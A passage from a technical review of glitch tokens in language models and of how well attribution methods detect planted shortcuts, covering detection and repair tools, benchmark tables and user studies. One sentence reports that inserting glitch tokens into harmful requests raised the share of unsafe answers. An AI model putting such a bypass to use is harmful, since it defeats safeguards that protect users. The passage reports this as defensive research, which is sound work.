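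The formula is less novel than it looks, because the score, like the ordinary length of the token's row, mostly measures how big the row is. The products *S*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>vk</sub> are the row's coordinates. The score adds up their sizes, while the length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Miyashita has not yet compared the candidates with a list of confirmed glitch tokens. In GPT-OSS-120B, one known glitch token, a Chinese phrase, scored about 0.87, close to the scores of a group of Chinese lottery advertisements and well below the average of 9.95. But many other candidates were harmless, such as reserved entries that stand for no text and, in Gemma, control characters.

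The same decomposition also shows which groups of tokens dominate the output table. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction favours English words printed with the long s, which went out of use around 1800. This suggests that the training data included many old books. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print, and these remained after the model was trained as an assistant. Unlike glitch tokens, these words probably appeared often in training, but their presence in the table doesn't show how readily the model would write them.

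### Finding them by clusters and internal activity

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4. The models used three tokenisers with 182,517 tokens in total. The study counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and found 7,895 such tokens.

Testing every token took about six hours per model on average. To save time, Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter, which links each token to the 50 tokens with the most similar embeddings and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, drops the clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens, and clusters the remaining tokens again, repeating this until there are no more clusters to drop. On eight open models this took less than an hour and a half on average. Of the tokens it reported, 99.44% were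 glitches, but it found only 63.20% of all glitch tokens, missing those that lie among normal tokens.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's internal activity to find tokens the model cannot repeat. It asks the model to repeat a random 10% of its tokens and records the attention weights and neuron activity in some of the later layers. It compresses each record to 75 numbers and trains a simple classifier to separate the tokens the model repeated from those it did not. The classifier then screens the other 90%, and the method tests each flagged token by asking the model to repeat it. On five open models, this took about an hour and a half on average, compared with nearly eight hours for GlitchHunter and 27 hours for testing every token.

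Every token that GlitchProber reported was a glitch, but this was guaranteed because its last step applies the same test that defines a glitch. The study reports that it found 64.47% of all glitch tokens, but the overall accuracy score of 0.86 would imply about 75%, so the actual share is unclear.

All these percentages depend on what counts as a glitch. Zhang and colleagues used only the repetition task and counted 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat, a fifth of its vocabulary. Li and colleagues used three tasks, yet their results imply about 2,300 in the same model. Their prompts included solved examples and the opening words of the answer, which probably made the tasks easier.

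The broader definitions also cover tokens that the model must have seen often. When Vicuna-13B was asked to spell "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", it wrote "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". Such cases may explain why glitch tokens made up 2% to 3% of the text in three collections of chat data, and why the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which share a tokeniser, had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. If a lack of training data were the only cause, the two lists should overlap much more.

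### Why highlighted words are a poor first test

Input attribution explains one output for one input, so it can score a glitch token only if the token is in that input. A token that hardly occurred in billions of pages of training data is unlikely to be in a developer's test set. A scan of the weights covers all 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8's vocabulary at once. The developer could instead write a prompt for each token, but then the answers would show which ones fail, and attribution would be unnecessary.

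Attribution scores might not reveal a glitch token. When a prompt asks the model to repeat a string, the string should get a high score whether or not the model has learned it. A glitch token can even get a low score with integrated gradients, where the score depends on how far the token's embedding is from the baseline. If the baseline is a vector of zeros and the untrained embedding is very short, that distance is tiny, so the token may look unimportant even though it caused the wrong answer.

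Attribution is more useful once somebody has noticed a bizarre answer to a long prompt. Removing one token at a time could then show which one caused it, and the developer could confirm this by asking the model to repeat that token.

### Gradients as a search tool

The slopes that attribution uses can also guide a search for new inputs. GlitchMiner, a method that Wu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, takes this approach. As Miyashita describes it, it looks for the tokens that make the model least certain of its next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

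*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a model has to repeat a normal token and gives the right answer 99%, with the last 1% spread evenly over 100 others. The entropy is about 0.15 bits. If a glitch token leads the model to spread everything evenly over 100 answers, it is 6.6 bits.

A gradient makes it cheap to guess which replacement would raise the entropy. If *e* is the embedding of the token now in the prompt and *e*′ that of a candidate, then

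*H*(*e*′) ≈ *H*(*e*) + (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*H*

One backward pass gives the slope ∇*H*, and simple arithmetic then estimates how much *H* would change if any other token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. The estimate is rough when the two tokens' embeddings are far apart, so the search has to run the model on the most promising candidates and continue from the best. An error in the slope wastes some computation but doesn't produce a false explanation, and nobody has to judge whether a highlighted word looks odd.

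A search for high-entropy outputs doesn't rely on glitch tokens being close together or having short embeddings, which is its main advantage over the weight-based methods. But it could miss a token that the model confidently gets wrong. ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", so the entropy of its output may have been low.

### Repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair glitch tokens while the model was running. They raised the activity of neurons that are active for nearly all normal tokens and lowered the activity of neurons that are normally inactive. This fixed 50.06% of the glitch tokens in their tests.

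Tang and colleagues changed how text is split into tokens and left the model unchanged. In one of their examples, a model identified "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when given "fort awesome". Deleting the merge rules behind all glitch tokens fixed 41% of them in Qwen3.8-27B, but also caused the damage to normal tokens described earlier. GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokeniser and replaces only the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text.

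A token may have dozens of alternative splits. GlitchPatch ranks them by how often the model has trouble with the pieces, then tries the best eight in full prompts. Each split *p* of a glitch token *g* that passes three basic checks gets the score

*U*(*g*, *p*) = *N*<sub>fix</sub>/12 − 2*N*<sub>reg</sub>/*m*<sub>+</sub> − 0.02Δ/8

The 12 is the number of test questions, *N*<sub>fix</sub> is how many the model gets right only after the split, *N*<sub>reg</sub> is how many it gets wrong only after the split, *m*<sub>+</sub> is how many it got right before, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally got four questions right, and a split with two extra tokens makes it get six others right but one of the original four wrong. The split's score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005, below the required 0.05, so GlitchPatch rejects it. The winning split must also pass four further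 questions.

On ten open models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average. The best alternative, which adds a small trained component to the model, fixed 70.73%, and GlitchProber's repair fixed 24.63%. GlitchPatch leaves normal tokens alone, so none got worse. It chose its splits using the same kinds of task as the final test, though with different wording, which probably raised its score. But it also led on more practical tasks, which were questions about names, exact copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the text. Accuracy on these rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for the best alternative.

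GlitchPatch can also reduce unsafe answers. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them without the repair and 6.1% with it. A developer has to rebuild the list of replacements for each new model, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

### Glitch tokens in current models

Tang and colleagues tested every token in each model's vocabulary. The table compares some open-weight models from 2026 with Llama 3.1, from 2024.

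| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Cannot repeat exactly | Fails repetition, spelling or length | Still fails after GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% | 1.5% |

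These figures are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, but they don't show that the problem has grown. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, while Tang and colleagues tested all of them and counted anything but an exact copy as a failure, even "website" for "bsite". The share of tokens that provoke truly strange answers is probably much closer to Land and Bartolo's range.

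There are no comparable counts for closed models. Willison (2025) linked to tests in which two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. For GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite individual forum posts, one of them a bug report about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly. These examples suggest that frontier models still have some glitch tokens, but they don't show how many.

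It is also unclear how many developers screen for these tokens before release. Land and Bartolo recommended such checks in 2024, and Google's Gemma team made a fix after hearing from them. Miyashita made a similar recommendation in 2026, citing a developer's estimate that a person could read through a 100,000-token vocabulary in about half a day. The open models of 2026 evidently came out with thousands of tokens they couldn't repeat exactly. Their developers may not have checked, or may have decided that strings users rarely type were not worth fixing.

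## Tests with planted shortcuts

A developer can confirm that a model mishandles a token by asking it to repeat the token. Shortcuts are harder to confirm, because a model that uses one usually gives the right answer, and nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a real model has learned. If an attribution method highlights "Spielberg" in a film review, the highlight alone doesn't show whether the model relies on the name or the method is wrong.

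Researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. They add a cue to the training data that reveals the label, check that the trained model relies on it, and then test whether attribution methods identify it. The impossibility theorems proved that attributions can mislead, and these experiments measure how often they do for the faults that researchers thought to plant.

### Three planted word patterns

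Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a detailed test with planted shortcuts on text. They started from an example in which attribution methods gave conflicting results for the same sentence and BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from LIME and from gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on which method they used.

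The researchers used short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added special tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that occurred nowhere in the original texts, and planted three patterns:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" give away the label only if another special token is also in the text.
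- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first gives away the label.

The multi-token patterns imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself. To plant a pattern, the researchers copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random places and labeled the copies by the rule, regardless of their content. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two more complex patterns, the researchers also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on that token alone.

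They then tested the models on texts that all contained the pattern. Models trained with the planted pattern got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts indicated the label, so the models with the planted fault must have used the special tokens. On ordinary texts, their accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points lower on average, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the fault.

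For each method, the researchers ranked the tokens in a text by score and measured precision:

precision = (planted tokens among the top *k*) / *k*

Here *k* is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other patterns. If a method ranks "#0" first, "film" second and "#1" ninth, its precision is 0.5. A second measure, the rank, is how far down the list a reader must go to find every planted token. In this example, the rank is nine. The table shows average precision on the full film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

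| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or "unknown" baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
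| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient length, one of the simplest methods, had a precision of at least 0.96 for BERT in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and pattern. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the more complex patterns. Gradient times input found every planted token in the LSTM when the shortcut was a single token, but only 35% when the shortcut depended on context. A method that works on single-token shortcuts can therefore fail on slightly harder ones.

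### How much the settings matter

The gradient for a token is a list of slopes, one for each number in its embedding, and a developer has to turn the list into one score. One option is the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Another is the average slope, in which positive and negative values cancel out. Slopes of 3 and −4 have a length of 5 but an average of −0.5.

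The gradient method worked only when the score was the gradient's length, not the average of its slopes. With average slopes, precision for BERT was between 0.34 and 0.46. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go through 43 to 74 tokens on average to find all the planted ones, compared with one or two using length. Bastings and colleagues found gradient length the most useful method for BERT, although some researchers reject it because it is always positive and so can't show which label a word favours. Bastings and colleagues think poor settings explain why another study, which averaged the slopes, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

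For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered most. When the planted shortcut was an ordered pair in short review sentences, precision for BERT was 0.71 with BERT's mask marker as the baseline, 0.31 with all zeros and 0.14 with padding. With the zero baseline, the results matched those of gradient times input in all nine BERT tests. This is probably because BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size before using it. Shrinking all the embeddings towards zero then hardly changes the output, so the gradients along the line from zero to the input add no information to the gradient at the input itself.

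Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference to integrated gradients. But with the mask marker as the baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced precision on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to about 0.28.

On the same task, LIME's precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Replacing words with the "unknown" marker usually worked better than replacing them with the mask marker or deleting them. The researchers suggest this is because BERT had seen the "unknown" marker, but not the mask marker, while learning the task.

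Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Even when a method has high precision, a reader may not understand the fault. For example, highlights on "#0" and "#1" show that both tokens matter, but not that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues planted no rules about grammar because they doubted that anyone could recognise such a rule from a dozen highlighted words.

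### More realistic faults

Anyone who read a few of these texts would notice "#0" without attribution. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that a planted fault should meet three conditions. The model must demonstrably have learned the fault. The fault must be learnable, meaning that the cue is common enough and either simpler or more reliable than the real task. It must also be natural, so that texts with the cue still read like real ones.

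A cue's coverage is the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity is the largest share of those texts that have the same label. If 30 of 1,000 reviews contain a word and 27 of those are positive, the word has a coverage of 3% and a productivity of 90%.

Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing "movie" from a set of film reviews. The remaining reviews were all genuine, but "movie" now occurred only in positive ones. A BERT classifier trained on them correctly classified only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie", about the same as guessing. Integrated gradients made the fault easy to notice in two reviews that contained the word, but did not reveal it in reviews that didn't.

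Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained "movie". If a developer looks at the highlights for 20 random reviews, the chance that at least one contains the word is at most

1 − (1 − 0.033)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 49%

Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on texts that contained the planted pattern, so their figures don't include this difficulty.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a cue that was natural and rare. They trained GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews, and put one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers changed the name in the test reviews.

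| Review | Name linked to praise | Original name | Name linked to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review whose name was associated with the wrong label. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of those reviews had the expected label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

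To find out how the name affected the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal state between reviews with different names. A few attention heads in the last layers picked up the name and pushed the output towards the label that went with it. The researchers turned this into an attribution method, called head-based token attribution:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>h</sub> *A*<sub>h,i</sub> × *D*<sub>h,i</sub>

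*A*<sub>h,i</sub> is the attention head *h* gives to token *i* from the last position. *D*<sub>h,i</sub> is how much the information the head takes from that token would raise one label's logit relative to the other's. The sum covers only heads with a large effect on the answer. If a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.5 and would move the logit gap by 4 at full attention, it adds 2 to the name's score. The method is therefore more informative than attention weights alone, which don't show what information a head passes on.

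The researchers compared head-based attribution with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. They tested each review twice, once with the planted name linked to criticism and once with a random name, and measured how well the name's score distinguished the two versions. Head-based attribution and LIME were about equally likely to score the planted name higher than a random one, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based attribution left a larger gap between the two groups of scores relative to their spread, so a developer could choose a cut-off more easily. It also needed only one run of the model per review, while LIME used 3,000.

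However, the researchers designed the method after studying this shortcut in the same kind of model, which probably gave it an advantage. The test also looked only at the scores of names, so it shows that a planted name scored higher than other names, but not that it stood out from the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a model may collect the meaning of a whole sentence at its full stop, in which case the method would highlight the full stop.

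Knowing which heads were responsible did help the researchers repair the model. After they switched those heads off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, down from 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point.

### Missing cues and useless words

A model that has learned a planted cue may still use other evidence as well, in which case the correct attribution isn't fully known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by first making the original labels unreliable. In a task with two labels, they kept each label with probability *r* and otherwise switched it, then added a cue that matched the new labels. Without the cue, no model can expect an accuracy above

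*p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, this limit is 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy must get nearly all of its success from the cue.

In their image experiments, models had to distinguish similar bird species, and the cues included watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness. Nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered part of the image, but none of the five methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on areas that made up 40% of the image.

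The methods were often better at showing that a model relied on the presence of a watermark than on its absence. If only one species has watermarks in the training images, a model can recognise the other by the lack of one. A method like LIME can cover up a watermark to see what changes, but it can't easily add one.

Zhou and colleagues tested this only on images, but text should have the same problem. Suppose a classifier labels every review negative unless it contains "masterpiece". In a review without that word, occlusion gives every word a score of zero, because removing any of them leaves the label unchanged. The label depends on the absence of "masterpiece", which highlighting words in the review cannot show.

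For text, the researchers tested attention weights in an LSTM. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model's accuracy was over 97%, and since the labels were random, it must have used these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text but received only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

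In a harder version, these words depended on the label in only one half of the review. When that was the second half, the words there received 12.0% of the attention, while the uninformative words in the first half received 12.6%. The results varied widely between runs, and attention in a transformer may behave differently, but this is good evidence against treating attention weights as attributions without checking them.

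Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version, these models nearly always selected the right words. In the harder version, they also selected words that didn't affect the classification, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they did.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train a similar one with a known cue and check that the chosen method finds it. Bastings and colleagues found that the best method and settings differed between BERT and the LSTM, which supports this advice. The check takes little compute for a small classifier. For a frontier model, it would probably have to use a retrained copy, and a method that finds a cue added in retraining may not find one learned earlier.

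### When the tester doesn't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution can reveal a shortcut that the tester doesn't suspect. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its other answers to the class paired with that cue, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

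The researchers compared attribution maps by visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows how closely the maps for images with a hospital tag resembled a perfect map, which highlights only the tag. A good method should score high for the faulty model, which relies on the tag, and low for the normal model, which does not use it.

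| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the scores were nearly the same for both models, and the plain gradient scored higher for the normal one. Even a tester who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would have had little reason to conclude that the model relied on it, since the highlight could have been a false alarm. For the blurred background, the methods didn't reliably reveal the fault even when the tester knew about it.

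To imitate a tester who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for images without it. If the maps look alike, the tester gets no warning. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. But a real tester has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. These limitations support the researchers' conclusion that the methods are ineffective here better than the similarity scores do.

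It is unclear how far the results apply to text. A planted word is visible, and a program can list the words that most often score high across a whole dataset. But some cues in text, such as a formal style, are spread over the whole input, like a blurred background. False alarms are also likely with text, though it's hard to say how common they are. Bastings and colleagues measured how high the planted tokens ranked in models that relied on them, which doesn't show how high they would rank in models that ignored them.

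### What people conclude from highlights

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

Without any explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad's maps, it was 3 in both, compared with 4 for the normal model. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but didn't lead them to reject it. In the group that had been warned, the maps made no statistically significant difference to the faulty model's ratings. Only one method led this group to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. That method measures how much the output depends on a concept the tester names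 in advance.

An earlier experiment, in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, covered four kinds of bug, again with images:

- a planted background, with every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest
- wrong labels on some of the training images
- random weights in part of the network
- images of a kind that the model had not learned to classify

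The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw images, predictions and attribution maps. They rejected the models with wrong labels, random weights or unfamiliar images, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The maps would have been little help in detecting wrong labels, because the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a model trained with the right label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.

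Attribution should be most useful for faults like the planted background, because the model can be right for the wrong reason. All the methods highlighted the background, and most people said the highlights were not where they expected. Yet they were less sure about rejecting this model than the others. Its median rating was 2 with gradients or SmoothGrad. With integrated gradients it was 3, the same as the normal model's.

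Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs. They might have paid more attention to the maps in a less familiar task. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the bird and dog images could classify them from the animal alone as well as from the background alone, so a map that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong.

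People can misread explanations that highlight important words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia in which darker colours marked words as more important to a fact-checking model, and asked them to rate the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7. The ratings depended partly on the colours of neighbouring words, even after accounting for the colour of the word itself.

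When the colours were random, "York" could seem more important if "New" had a darker colour, because people read the two words as a unit. A dark word that wasn't part of the same phrase made its neighbour seem less important. With real SHAP scores, the direction of these effects was different, but neighbouring words still influenced the ratings. Word length and capital letters also affected the ratings. Jacovi and colleagues show that people misread highlights, but they don't show that this makes people miss faults.

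More recent studies with text suggest that people need more than single words. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words that a fake-review detector relied on. They often ignored the highlights or made up explanations unrelated to how the model worked. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns. However, they tended to accept suggestions that agreed with their own ideas, so the suggestions may not help them find a fault they don't expect.

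*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) also concerns fake reviews. People rated explanations written by a language model above highlighted words on all six measures, with the largest differences for satisfaction and ease of understanding. But a well-written explanation can be unfaithful, and these ratings measure what people like, not whether the explanations helped anyone find an error.

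*What's the Difference?* (2025) did measure how often participants succeeded at finding a known difference between two groups of texts, as a developer might need to do after changing a model or its prompt. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed a difference involving gender, and only 25% noticed one involving crops. Showing them the combination of words that distinguished the groups raised the success rate, especially for crops. These combinations came from comparing many texts, not from attribution, so the result supports summarising words across a dataset more than highlighting them in one text. None of the three studies tested whether people could use highlighted words to find a planted fault in a text model.

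### Finding shortcuts without highlights

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, avoid the problem of reading highlights by automating the whole search. Their method doesn't use attribution. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example depending on whether the second sentence contains "never".
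2. A program runs the code on 5,000 texts and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label. It confirms each link on texts that it didn't use to find it.
3. The program looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. If the classifier chooses the linked label unusually often for these texts, it may be relying on the pattern.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and a second language model checks the edits.

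The effect of removing a pattern is

Δ*p* = *p*(linked label | edited text) − *p*(linked label | original text)

If the edit lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.65, Δ*p* is −0.15. The method counts the pattern as a shortcut if the average drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Ravuru and Srivastava studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They tested whether the classifiers relied on patterns linked to particular labels in the training data. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests for such a link, including shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold. A strong link in the training data is therefore not enough to show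 that a model uses a pattern as a shortcut.

On two sets of film reviews, the method tested 13 patterns and found no shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because most of the patterns were sentiment words, which are relevant to the task. Using the confirmed patterns to correct BERT's training raised its score on the HANS test by 12.58 percentage points, to about 65%.

Wang and colleagues, in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, compared datasets to separate shortcuts from legitimate words. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this comparison can miss shortcuts because datasets collected in similar ways often share them, and their method needs no second dataset.

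UNMASK looked for natural shortcuts instead of planted ones, so the results can't show how many it missed. Researchers had already described the most important ones it found, and the training data of the language model that proposed them may have included those descriptions. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six did not keep the right answer, and an edit can also change more than the intended pattern. When patterns occur together, the method removes them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. It also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

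### Attribution for suspected shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues report mostly negative results, but they accept that attribution can help confirm a suspected shortcut if the cue is visible. The tester has to look at inputs that contain the cue and attribute the output the cue is supposed to favour. The results for gradient length in BERT support this for text, at least for planted tokens that fully determine the label.

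A tester who suspects a particular word can remove or replace it and see whether the model's answer changes. Eshuijs and colleagues changed actors' names to show that their model relied on them, and Ravuru and Srivastava used edits to confirm every shortcut. When the tester has only one suspicion to check, attribution adds little to this direct test, which the tester should run anyway because attribution produces false alarms.

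False alarms matter more when there are many suspicious words to check. Suppose a model relies on 5 of 100 suspicious words, and a method highlights 95% of those 5 words and 30% of the others. At these invented rates, the method would produce about 5 correct highlights and 28 false alarms, so only about one highlighted word in seven would be a real shortcut.

Gradient methods could still be useful as a first filter because they score a whole text at once, while testing by editing takes a separate run for each word. A developer could compute scores for the whole dataset, list the words that most often score highest, and test the odd ones by replacing them. Mudrakarta and colleagues found the trigger words for their table model from a similar list. Because a program would go through all the texts, finding a cue that appears in only 3% of them would no longer depend on luck. But someone would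 still have to pick out the odd words, and could miss a cue like "movie", which doesn't look odd in a list of words from film reviews.

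## Explaining failures on standard benchmarks

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which words an attribution should highlight. They don't know this for ordinary errors, but contrastive attribution can start from the right answer, which a benchmark supplies. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan and colleagues studied errors on four benchmarks. IFEval tests instruction following, GAIA2 tests tasks carried out through simulated apps such as a calendar, MATH tests mathematics, and EvalPlus tests coding. The errors came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and Qwen3-0.6B on the other three, both much smaller than frontier models.

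### From a wrong answer to two tokens

Before anyone can attribute a wrong answer in this way, they have to reduce it to one choice between two tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the first wrong token. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each pick the token at which the answer goes wrong. People then check the cases in which at least two of the four agree.
2. Choose an alternative. The researchers look for a better token among the ten that the model considered most probable at that point, then among the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and otherwise pick one themselves. The alternative counts only if putting it in place of the wrong token leads to a correct answer.
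3. Attribute the gap between the two logits to the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far. This step uses AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.
4. If the highlighted words explain nothing, build an attribution graph.

The gap also has to be larger than 1, so the model must have given the wrong token more than *e* ≈ 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Words with positive scores favour the wrong token, and words with negative scores favour the alternative.

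The first wrong token is hard to locate exactly. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. Counting picks up to three tokens apart as agreement raises this to 87% to 89%, and people approved 86% to 97% of those. But a three-token difference can matter a lot, because the attribution explains the choice at one position, and the model being explained may have been choosing between quite different things three tokens earlier.

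### The failures that remain

Most failures never reached the third step.

| Benchmark | Failures | With a usable token pair | Lost because no alternative restored the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% (about 55) | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% (about 51) | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% (about 37) | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% (about 53) | 36.8% |

In all, about 196 of 926 failures had a usable pair. On EvalPlus, another 43.3% were excluded because the researchers could not identify a first wrong token. The study's findings about the causes of failure apply only to the remaining fifth.

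That fifth is a biased sample, because it contains failures that depend on a single token and from which the model could recover with one correction. Answers that follow a bad plan from the start, or that require knowledge the model lacks, would mostly be excluded. Tan and colleagues deliberately kept the rule strict to get clear comparisons. They also tried three other alternatives for each of 12 cases, and on average about 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of alternative matters little when a case has one, but the test didn't cover failures that had none.

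The number of cases behind some results is also unclear. The percentages imply about 145 usable cases on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix gives the total as 57.

### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where the alternative was " and".

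In the small model, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma. When Tan and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same text, "commas" had a clearly negative score, so it correctly favoured " and". They conclude that the instruction had too little influence on the small model.

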